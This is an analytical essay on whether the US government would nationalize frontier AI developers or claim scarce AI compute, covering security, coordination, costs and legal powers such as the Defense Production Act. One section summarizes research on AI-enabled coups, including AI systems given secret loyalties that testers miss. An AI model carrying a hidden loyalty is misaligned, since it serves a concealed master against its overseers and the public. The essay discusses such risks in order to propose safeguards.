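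Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls on the American left to expropriate an industry that he considers too dangerous in private hands. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if investors abandon them. In that case, the government would be stepping in to keep inference running on machines that would presumably otherwise sit idle.

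In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes all of this and notes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control or state ownership.

Convergence Analysis's forecast has been more accurate so far. In 2026 the government tested models before release, switched two of them off, punished a supplier for refusing contract terms and discussed buying shares, all without taking over a developer. This does not refute Aschenbrenner. He expected Washington to become seriously alarmed suddenly, and only around 2026 or 2027, so his forecast also implies a gradual start.

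### Security, rivals and competition

Supporters of a single project argue first that it would better protect model weights from theft. A rival state that copies the weights gets the model without having to train it. Many developers' employees can get close to the weights, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. *Situational Awareness* argues that no private company could keep its weights from a determined state without help from American intelligence agencies, and that this alone would justify a government project.

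The security argument seems to justify government protection of AI developers more than government ownership of them. Officials could vet staff and guard data centers at four developers, though this would cost more than doing so at one. A single project would also be a more valuable target, because everything worth stealing would be in one place. For some uses, preventing theft would protect only a short lead, since open models trail closed ones by only about half a year in cyber operations. The argument is strongest if AI progress becomes so fast that a half-year lead decides a war.

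Coordination is a better argument for merging. Competing developers may each want to spend a few months checking that a new model is safe, but fear that the others won't wait. A single project could take those months. Forethought, a research organization, considers this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) and is unsure about the overall effect. One project would end the race among Western developers, but it might lead China to speed up. The essay tentatively opposes centralization, mainly because of the power one project would hold over everyone else.

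*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals such as China would be more likely to sabotage an American Manhattan Project for AI than to let the United States build something that could leave them permanently at its mercy. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It describes a situation in which any state that tries to dominate can expect attacks on its training runs, starting with hacking and escalating to strikes on data centers.

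A cluster drawing 7.4 gigawatts would be impossible to hide from satellites. But a private developer with the same lead and data center might provoke the same response from rivals, so the objection applies to any bid for dominance, public or private. State ownership adds to the risk mainly by removing any doubt about what the model is for. A strike on one huge site would also cut off ordinary users of any commercial service still running there.

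Losing competition would hurt the government as well as companies. The Pentagon could drop Claude because other developers were ready to replace it. If a single national project produced a bad model, or spent a year building the wrong thing, the government would have no other supplier to turn to.

### What exclusive access would let a few people do

The most serious objection to a single state project is that leaders could use its AI to take or keep power illegally. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that nobody has ever seized a country alone. A president who ignores an election, or a general who moves against a president, needs soldiers, police, clerks and engineers. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or work slowly, and coups often fail because enough of them do. If AI can do their work, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

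The paper describes three ways this could happen. Developers or officials could build AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. Someone could give a system a secret loyalty that testers miss. Or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning while everyone who might resist has only ordinary tools. A single state project creates the conditions for the third almost by definition. It would also make the first two easier, because fewer outsiders could inspect its models.

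By the earlier estimate, 100,000 agents need at most about 100,000 chips, a small share of any national project's capacity. A few officials could therefore command the equivalent of a large ministry's staff without slowing chatbot service for other users.

This also means that priority access is much less dangerous than exclusive access. If the army goes first in a shortage, judges, newspapers and the opposition wait longer but still use the same model. Access becomes exclusive when officials keep the best model for themselves, or take so many chips that others have none left to run it on.

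AI agents cannot occupy a parliament, so for now a coup still needs people with guns, who can refuse. The argument applies more directly to slower abuses, such as monitoring every critic or replacing the civil servants who would have objected to an unlawful order. Models might refuse too, as Claude has refused some government requests, but that protection would end if someone trained them to comply.

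Davidson and his coauthors propose limits that would work with or without a national project. They say developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and let outsiders test them for secret loyalties. They also say governments should buy from several developers, keep records of high-stakes use, and share strong capabilities among independent bodies, so that legislatures and courts can check the executive with tools as good as its own.

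The last proposal is itself a small claim on capacity. Running ten agents around the clock for each of the 535 members of Congress would take between about 1,000 and 5,000 chips. Making the access independent would be harder. If the executive branch ran the machines, it could read Congress's questions or find a technical reason to cut off the service during a dispute. Congress would therefore need its own machines and its own copy of the weights, which could also be stolen.

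Aschenbrenner sees some of the danger. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials of a new one. Confirmation would help at the start, but it would not tell senators what those officials were asking the model to do a year later.

His main answer is that private control concentrates power too. If superintelligence is a weapon, leaving it with developers gives control of it to a few unelected chief executives, one of whom, in his view, might be able to overthrow the government. Constitutions, courts and military tradition have restrained American governments for more than two centuries, whereas he says the special arrangements AI companies designed to restrain themselves collapsed at their first test. He is presumably referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire Altman in 2023.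 Sanders and Ackerman, on the left, take a similar view of the executives.

They have a point about a company that gets far ahead of all the others. Its leaders would have the same exclusive access as the officials in Davidson's argument, with fewer legal duties and no voters to answer to. But that is a reason to stop any single group from having exclusive access, and merging the developers would create such a group. In 2026 Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, the Pentagon could go to another developer, and both had to defend their actions in court. With one project under the president, neither the refusal nor the switch would have been possible.

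## Would a government claim scarce human-level AI first?

"Human-level" here means AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as a skilled person. While the frontier developers are still private and competing, a government that wants priority access has to decide whether to use its powers against companies that already sell to it. The argument that it would has five premises.

1. Early human-level AI will be scarce.
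2. States will value it highly for security.
3. They will not be able to get enough by paying for it or by running it on their own machines.
4. They have the legal power to compel supply.
5. What they gain by compelling supply will exceed what it costs.

If all five premises are true, we should expect a government to put itself ahead of commercial users. A government simply outbidding other customers wouldn't confirm the argument, because the third premise is that money will not be enough.

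The premises are also in tension. If human-level AI is cheap, a government can buy what it needs, but if it is expensive, businesses that have to give it up will lose a great deal, which counts against the fifth premise. The argument is strongest when the price is between these extremes, or when money can't quickly fix the shortage.

### Scarcity in the first months

Suppose a developer has half a million GB300 chips and uses half of them for inference. It could run about 240,000 to 1.4 million agents, based on the earlier rough figures for the best models. That is fewer than one agent for every hundred American workers. If the first human-level model needed ten times as much computing per agent, the same chips would run only 24,000 to 140,000. A government order for 100,000 agents could then take most or all of the supply.

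A scarcity of human-level AI may not last long, since capacity is growing several-fold a year and cheaper models soon match the best ones. It may also have no clear beginning. AI is already good at programming and mathematics but cannot yet run an office, so there may never be a first batch of human-level agents for officials to claim. OpenAI welcomed customers to "the AGI era" when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and no government is known to have compelled it to supply anyone.

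Even a short shortage could matter. The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 lasted 38 days, so an equivalent model that became cheap six months later would have come too late for it. The first premise is therefore plausible for the newest model in its first months, but much weaker for AI that is merely good enough for the task, which is what most government offices need.

### How much security agencies want it

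In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published some of the best evidence for the second premise. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The quickest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

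At the median cost of $168 per run, the $200 million ceiling of one of the Pentagon's 2025 awards would buy about 1.19 million runs, or fewer if the average cost is higher. No intelligence agency urgently needs to enter a million networks. An agency could make a hundred attempts on each of 10,000 networks and have money left over, so its budget would not limit it.

Real targets would be harder in some ways. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A setup error gave the models more internal access than the institute intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to navigate but also fewer ways in. If these differences made a real network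 a hundred times as expensive to enter, each attempt would cost $16,800, and $200 million would still pay for about 11,900 attempts.

The result supports the second premise but weakens the third. An agency that can do something so valuable for $168 can easily outbid a company that wants the same capacity to answer customers' emails. The agency also needs surprisingly little capacity, since the 1.19 million runs would take about 18 million hours, or about 2,100 agents running for a year.

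Defending networks could take more. An agency might want agents to search all the software behind a country's hospitals and power grid, and to keep searching as it changes. But the flaws they find still have to be fixed. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Software makers have been issuing patches at record rates, although Martin notes that attacks had not risen comparably by September. If hospitals can install only so many patches a month, a government gains little by doubling the number of agents that look for flaws.

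Wartime use is another measure of demand. *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's use of Maven, the Palantir system that helps plan strikes, peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day during the Iran campaign. Use on classified networks rose 89% from one month to the next. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said his biggest fear was "can we keep up?" rather than the adversary.

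Twenty billion tokens takes little hardware to produce. Epoch AI's calibrated estimate is that a single rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6 can produce about 35 billion output tokens a day. Larger models, long inputs and busy hours could raise the Pentagon's real need to dozens of racks, which is still a tiny fraction of a developer's fleet. Stanley's fear makes more sense if the machines in short supply were those authorized for secret work.

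Agents that could replace analysts, programmers and planners would greatly increase government demand, because a ministry could use one for almost every employee. The strongest evidence that officials badly want the best models is that the NSA was using Mythos in April, as Axios reported, while the Pentagon, its parent department, was defending its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

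That episode also shows that treating a state as a single customer can be misleading. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that agencies seek exceptions when they dislike a policy another agency has set through its contract. In a shortage, the NSA, the army and the Energy Department would also compete with one another. A president would have to rank them before deciding how far to move banks down the queue.

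### What 100,000 agents would cost

The British test gives a rough price for an agent's time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour and GPT-6 Astra's about $10. Running 100,000 agents at $10 an hour all year would cost

100,000 × 8,760 hours × $10 ≈ $8.8 billion.

A shortage could push the price much higher.

| Price per agent-hour | 100,000 agents for a year | Agents that $200 million pays for, for a year |
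|---|---|---|
| $10 | $8.8 billion | 2,283 |
| $100 | $88 billion | 228 |
| $1,000 | $876 billion | 23 |

A large state could afford the cost in the first row. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced AI chips for American spy agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), which reprinted a New York Times story. The cost in the bottom row is roughly what the United States spends on its military in a year. At that price, a government would buy far fewer agents and give them only its most important work, though it could still run 1,000 of them for $8.8 billion.

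Compulsion would do little to help a government that could not afford to pay $1,000 an hour. A priority order only changes who is served first. The Pentagon still has to pay the developer's normal price, and an agency normally cannot place an order that Congress has not funded. If other customers are paying $1,000 an hour, a priority order for 100,000 agents also costs $876 billion a year. Requisition would not easily avoid that cost, because courts usually set compensation at market value.

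A priority order saves the government money when the posted price is too low to balance supply and demand. This happens often, because developers tend to ration with quotas and waiting lists instead of raising prices. Suppose a developer charges $10 an hour and has a long queue of customers who would pay $100. The government could use a priority order to take 100,000 agents for a year for $8.8 billion, when the customers it displaces would have paid $88 billion. The developer could raise its prices for everyone before the next order, which would remove part of the government's advantage.

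An order is also useful when the government can pay for computing capacity but none is available. A developer may have promised its capacity to other customers for the next year, and breaking those contracts voluntarily could make it liable for large damages. A rated order lets it break them with legal protection, so some developers might welcome one, especially if they already wanted to help the government.

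### Government-owned computers and classified clouds

American spy agencies have already been unable to buy enough computing power in time. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a lack of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips kept the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. Those networks run mostly on Amazon Web Services machines that are physically separate from the commercial cloud. The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for the power and liquid cooling the new chips need. Even if Congress had approved the $9 billion at once, the agencies would have waited a long time for suitable data centers.

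This is the best evidence for the third premise, but it doesn't suggest that a government would claim commercial inference capacity, because the CIA could not safely have sent its secrets to OpenAI's ordinary data centers. An agency with such secrets has more reason to put a priority rating on its own order for servers, cooling equipment and electrical transformers. Commercial users would then lose capacity indirectly, because the chips would never reach a developer's data center.

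The Pentagon wants to own many more of these machines. Its fiscal year 2027 budget request includes money for a program called AI Arsenal, which aims to move from "scattered clusters" of chips to a network of secure data centers, according to DefenseScoop. A Pentagon official called it "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure", ExecutiveGov reports.

In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress that the largest centers would have at least 100 megawatts of computing. Regional centers would have at least 10 megawatts, and troops in the field would get portable units of up to 1 megawatt. A GB300 chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 100 megawatts would power about 50,000 of them. By the earlier figures, those chips could run between 48,000 and 290,000 agents on the best models. A few such centers would meet most of the needs considered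 here unless officials filled them with training runs, which Stanley gives as a main purpose of the largest centers.

New infrastructure normally takes the Pentagon three to five years, and until it is ready Stanley wants to use the capacity that industry already has. He also supports this on principle, saying that the Pentagon should "leverage – not compete with" commercial innovation. The army is adding data centers without paying for them up front. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the investment firm Carlyle and the data center company CyrusOne will finance, build and run sites on army land in Texas and Utah. Hosting the sites doesn't give the government first claim on their computing capacity, so the contracts would have to grant it.

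OpenAI's chief global affairs officer proposed a version of this in a May letter to congressional leaders (Lehane, 2026). The letter asks for "strategic compute", meaning chips, data centers, power and operators ready for government use, and compares it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. It also cites Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that could run OpenAI's o3 model securely because the government already had the machine. OpenAI has a financial interest in the proposal, since it would probably sell the models that ran on such a reserve, but Venado is a good example of why it helps to have hardware ready in advance.

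The comparison with oil is weaker because oil stored in 2026 can still be burned in 2036, while an unused hour on a chip is lost. After a few years, the chip may also be too slow or have too little memory for the newest model. A government that stockpiles chips therefore has to keep them busy, replace them often, or pay a lot for them to sit idle. It also needs a license for the latest closed model, even if it owns the data center.

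### Standby contracts

A government can avoid paying for idle machines by letting companies use them until an emergency. The US government has had this arrangement with American airlines for decades. Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* explains that airlines commit selected planes by contract, and the military calls on them when it runs short of its own. In return, the airlines get access to the government's peacetime transport business.

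The military can call up the fleet in three stages, for minor regional crises, major wars and national mobilization, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In August 2021 it used the first stage to move people who had fled Afghanistan. The contracts specify in advance who provides what, so officials don't have to design a claim during a crisis. The program grew out of the DPA, and an airline that refuses to join knows the government has stronger powers.

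SCSP, a Washington think tank focused on technology competition, proposed a similar Strategic Compute Reserve in 2026. Its researcher Andreas Theodoropoulos argues in a video that a war with China would need far more computing than the Pentagon plans to have, even with a budget request for AI infrastructure that SCSP puts at nearly $30 billion.

A standby contract could cost the government much less than reserving machines. Reserving 100,000 agents at $10 an hour each costs $8.8 billion a year, whether or not anyone uses them. Under a standby contract, the developer could sell that capacity to customers who agree to give it up at short notice. If those customers wanted a 10% discount, the government could cover it for about $880 million a year and pay the full price only during an emergency. Cloud companies already sell interruptible machines at a discount, so the technical arrangements are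 familiar.

An ordinary data center cannot be made classified as quickly as a passenger plane can be readied to carry soldiers, so a government would have to authorize part of the reserve for classified work in advance, and commercial customers might not be allowed to use that part. A government might also need data centers for longer than it needs planes. Airlines can spare some planes for a few weeks, but a government that found 100,000 agents useful might never want to give them back.

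The US Space Force has been adapting the idea to commercial satellites since 2023 and has signed its first small pilot contracts. Federal Times (2023) quotes its chief, General Chance Saltzman, on the need to plan early and agree on expectations. David Gauthier, a former official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, doubted that the program could work like the air fleet, which can call on hundreds of aircraft. Frontier AI is more like the satellite market, because only a few companies supply it. A reserve built on three developers could lose a third of its capacity if one refused to renew its contract.

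The government has also considered a reserve of computers before. During the Covid-19 pandemic, companies, universities and national laboratories volunteered time on their supercomputers for research on the virus. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed a permanent version for national crises. OODA Loop notes that the plan took the air fleet and the merchant marine as models, and that the pandemic effort delayed other scientific projects. Volunteers accepted those delays for a popular cause and a limited time, but a developer facing fierce commercial competition might offer much less.

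### Emergency phone lines and exclusive satellite images

Telephone companies already give the American government permanent priority when their networks are congested. Approved officials and emergency workers can dial a special number and enter a PIN, and their call goes ahead of others waiting for a line. The main landline service, the Government Emergency Telecommunications Service, does not cut off calls in progress. A similar service covers mobile phones. Most people have never heard of either, because the calls are few and short.

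A developer could easily offer telephone-style priority for short requests. A hospital official who asks a model how to contain a cyberattack needs a few seconds of priority, which would barely slow down a rack serving hundreds of people. Agents would be harder to accommodate, since each one may use capacity for hours and start other agents. If the government got the same priority for 100,000 agents, there might be no capacity left for anyone else. A priority system for AI would therefore need a limit on how much capacity the government can use, as well as a list of approved users.

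When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the National Imagery and Mapping Agency paid Space Imaging about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to pictures of the country from the company's Ikonos satellite, which took the sharpest commercial images then on sale. The government paid even though it had a legal power, known as shutter control, to restrict what the company could photograph or sell. The arrangement lasted about two months.

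The purchase is a good counterexample to the idea that governments use compulsion whenever they can. All the conditions for compulsion seemed to be present, since there was a war, one company had the best product, and officials had legal authority. By paying instead, officials avoided a legal fight over press freedom and kept a supplier they would need again.

But exclusivity was cheap because hardly anyone else was buying pictures of Afghanistan, and Ikonos could go on photographing the rest of the world for other customers. The same $1.9 million covers about 25 minutes of Anthropic's computing. For exclusive use of a leading AI model, the government would have to replace the revenue from all the model's other customers. In the Ikonos deal, the government had better satellites of its own and seems to have wanted mainly to keep the pictures from others. An agency could want exclusivity over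 an AI model for the same reason, even without enough work to use all the computing capacity.

### Whether legal power is enough

The fourth premise holds for only a few states, since most governments have no frontier developer in their jurisdiction. The United States does, and it can compel one as long as Congress keeps renewing the DPA.

The current administration is willing to use the Act. In March 2026 Trump gave the Energy Department authority to use Title I directly for energy needs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. In April he issued further decisions to support the power grid, gas, coal and oil. The Pentagon requested $30.4 billion in DPA funding for 2027, nearly 100 times what Congress had provided for 2026. Most of this is meant to expand supply, but an administration that treats coal plants as a defense need could easily treat AI as one too.

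The government may also get priority without using this power, because a developer that expects a rated order may prefer to offer capacity on terms it can negotiate. Outsiders would then see an ordinary contract, which makes the argument hard to test. Without a public order, they cannot easily tell whether the government went first because it paid, because it asked, or because the developer feared a rated order.

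### What a claim would cost

In the earlier example, displaced customers lose time they valued at $88 billion and save the $8.8 billion they would have paid for it. Their net loss of about $79 billion appears in no agency's budget. Compulsion is therefore tempting to officials, who get the benefit while others bear most of the cost. But a bank that loses its agents can complain to Congress, and a hospital that depends on them may have a stronger claim to the machines than many government offices.

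Requisition could also discourage investment. Suppose a data center earns $1 billion in a normal year and $3 billion in a shortage year, and one year in five is a shortage year. On average it earns $1.4 billion a year. If officials always took its capacity at the normal price during shortages, the average would fall 29%, to $1 billion. Some data centers would no longer be worth building, and the next shortage would be worse. Shortages do seem to encourage investment. According to The Next Web, Anthropic was raising money in the spring partly to get enough machines to run Mythos at scale.

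Government demand could instead encourage investment if the government is a reliable customer. A ten-year contract for a fixed amount of capacity at market prices would make a data center easier to finance. Investors would probably tolerate one wartime rated order with a clear end date. They would worry much more about a government that took capacity whenever it was short of money. Nobody has measured either effect for AI.

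A developer could also try to avoid government orders by moving abroad, but it can't easily move half a million chips, a power supply and thousands of employees, and an American company would remain subject to American law even if it did. Withholding a model would be easier. An ordinary rated order probably doesn't cover a model that the developer has never sold, so a developer that feared such orders could use its best model only for its own research and sell an older one. The government would then have less access than before it threatened to use them. Officials could respond with an allocation order, but they would first have to know that the model existed and what it could do.

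Agencies might also waste the capacity they claimed. At $10 an hour, 100,000 agents cost $730 million a month even if nobody gives them any work. Many could easily sit idle, since GenAI.mil's users could not connect a model to their inboxes in September 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* warns that the government has too few AI security specialists and that hiring normally takes months when a crisis allows only days. Each new model may also need security approval before anyone can use it on a government network. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes continuous monitoring, which the government already uses for some frequently updated software, so that agencies don't have to repeat the approval for every version.

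Better agents might solve part of this by helping to set up their own work. Until they do, an agency that can use only 10,000 agents has no good reason to take 100,000, and an order for 10,000 would displace far fewer customers. The fifth premise is therefore easier to accept for a small, urgent claim than for a large, open-ended one.

### War, a single supplier and a sudden jump

War changes the balance most. It raises the value of each day's work, makes the public more willing to accept losses, and leaves no time to build more capacity. It can also reduce supply: Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles had struck commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the 2026 campaign. If attacks destroyed part of a developer's fleet, military and commercial users would compete for what was left.

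Yet the Iran war led to no publicly known order for AI capacity, even though Maven's use rose sharply and officials worried about keeping up. War alone does not seem to be enough to prompt such an order when the military's needs are small compared with the market. A long war with China would be a more serious test, because it could interrupt the supply of new chips from Taiwan and the Pentagon might want agents for logistics, intelligence, cyber operations and weapons design all at once.

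With only one supplier, the government would lose its easiest alternative, which is to switch developers as the Pentagon did with Claude. If the only developer whose model could find a certain kind of flaw refused the government's terms or had no spare capacity, officials could not turn to another. They would also have more to lose by antagonizing it, since they would need its next model too. I expect they would start with money and private pressure, as they did over Mythos, and issue an order if the developer kept refusing or had already sold its capacity to others.

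AI ability can jump suddenly between budgets, leaving agencies unprepared. In April the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. By December, two models were succeeding against a much harder network on every attempt. The institute had spent five months building that network and had expected it to challenge models for much longer.

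The American budget process is slower than that. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that while the $9 billion request for chips waited for Congress, officials were moving $800 million from other uses to get computing capacity sooner. At $10 an hour per agent, $800 million would pay for 100,000 agents for 33 days, slightly less time than the Iran air campaign lasted. At $100 an hour, it would last a little over three days, and a priority order would make it last longer only if the developer's posted price was lower.

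Officials may first react to a jump in capability by restricting access to the model, as they did with Mythos and GPT-5.6. That can postpone the conflict over capacity, because a model with only a hundred approved users has enough capacity left for the NSA. Users start competing for capacity when the developer releases the model to everyone. A compulsory claim is therefore most likely if a war is under way at that point and no rival has caught up.
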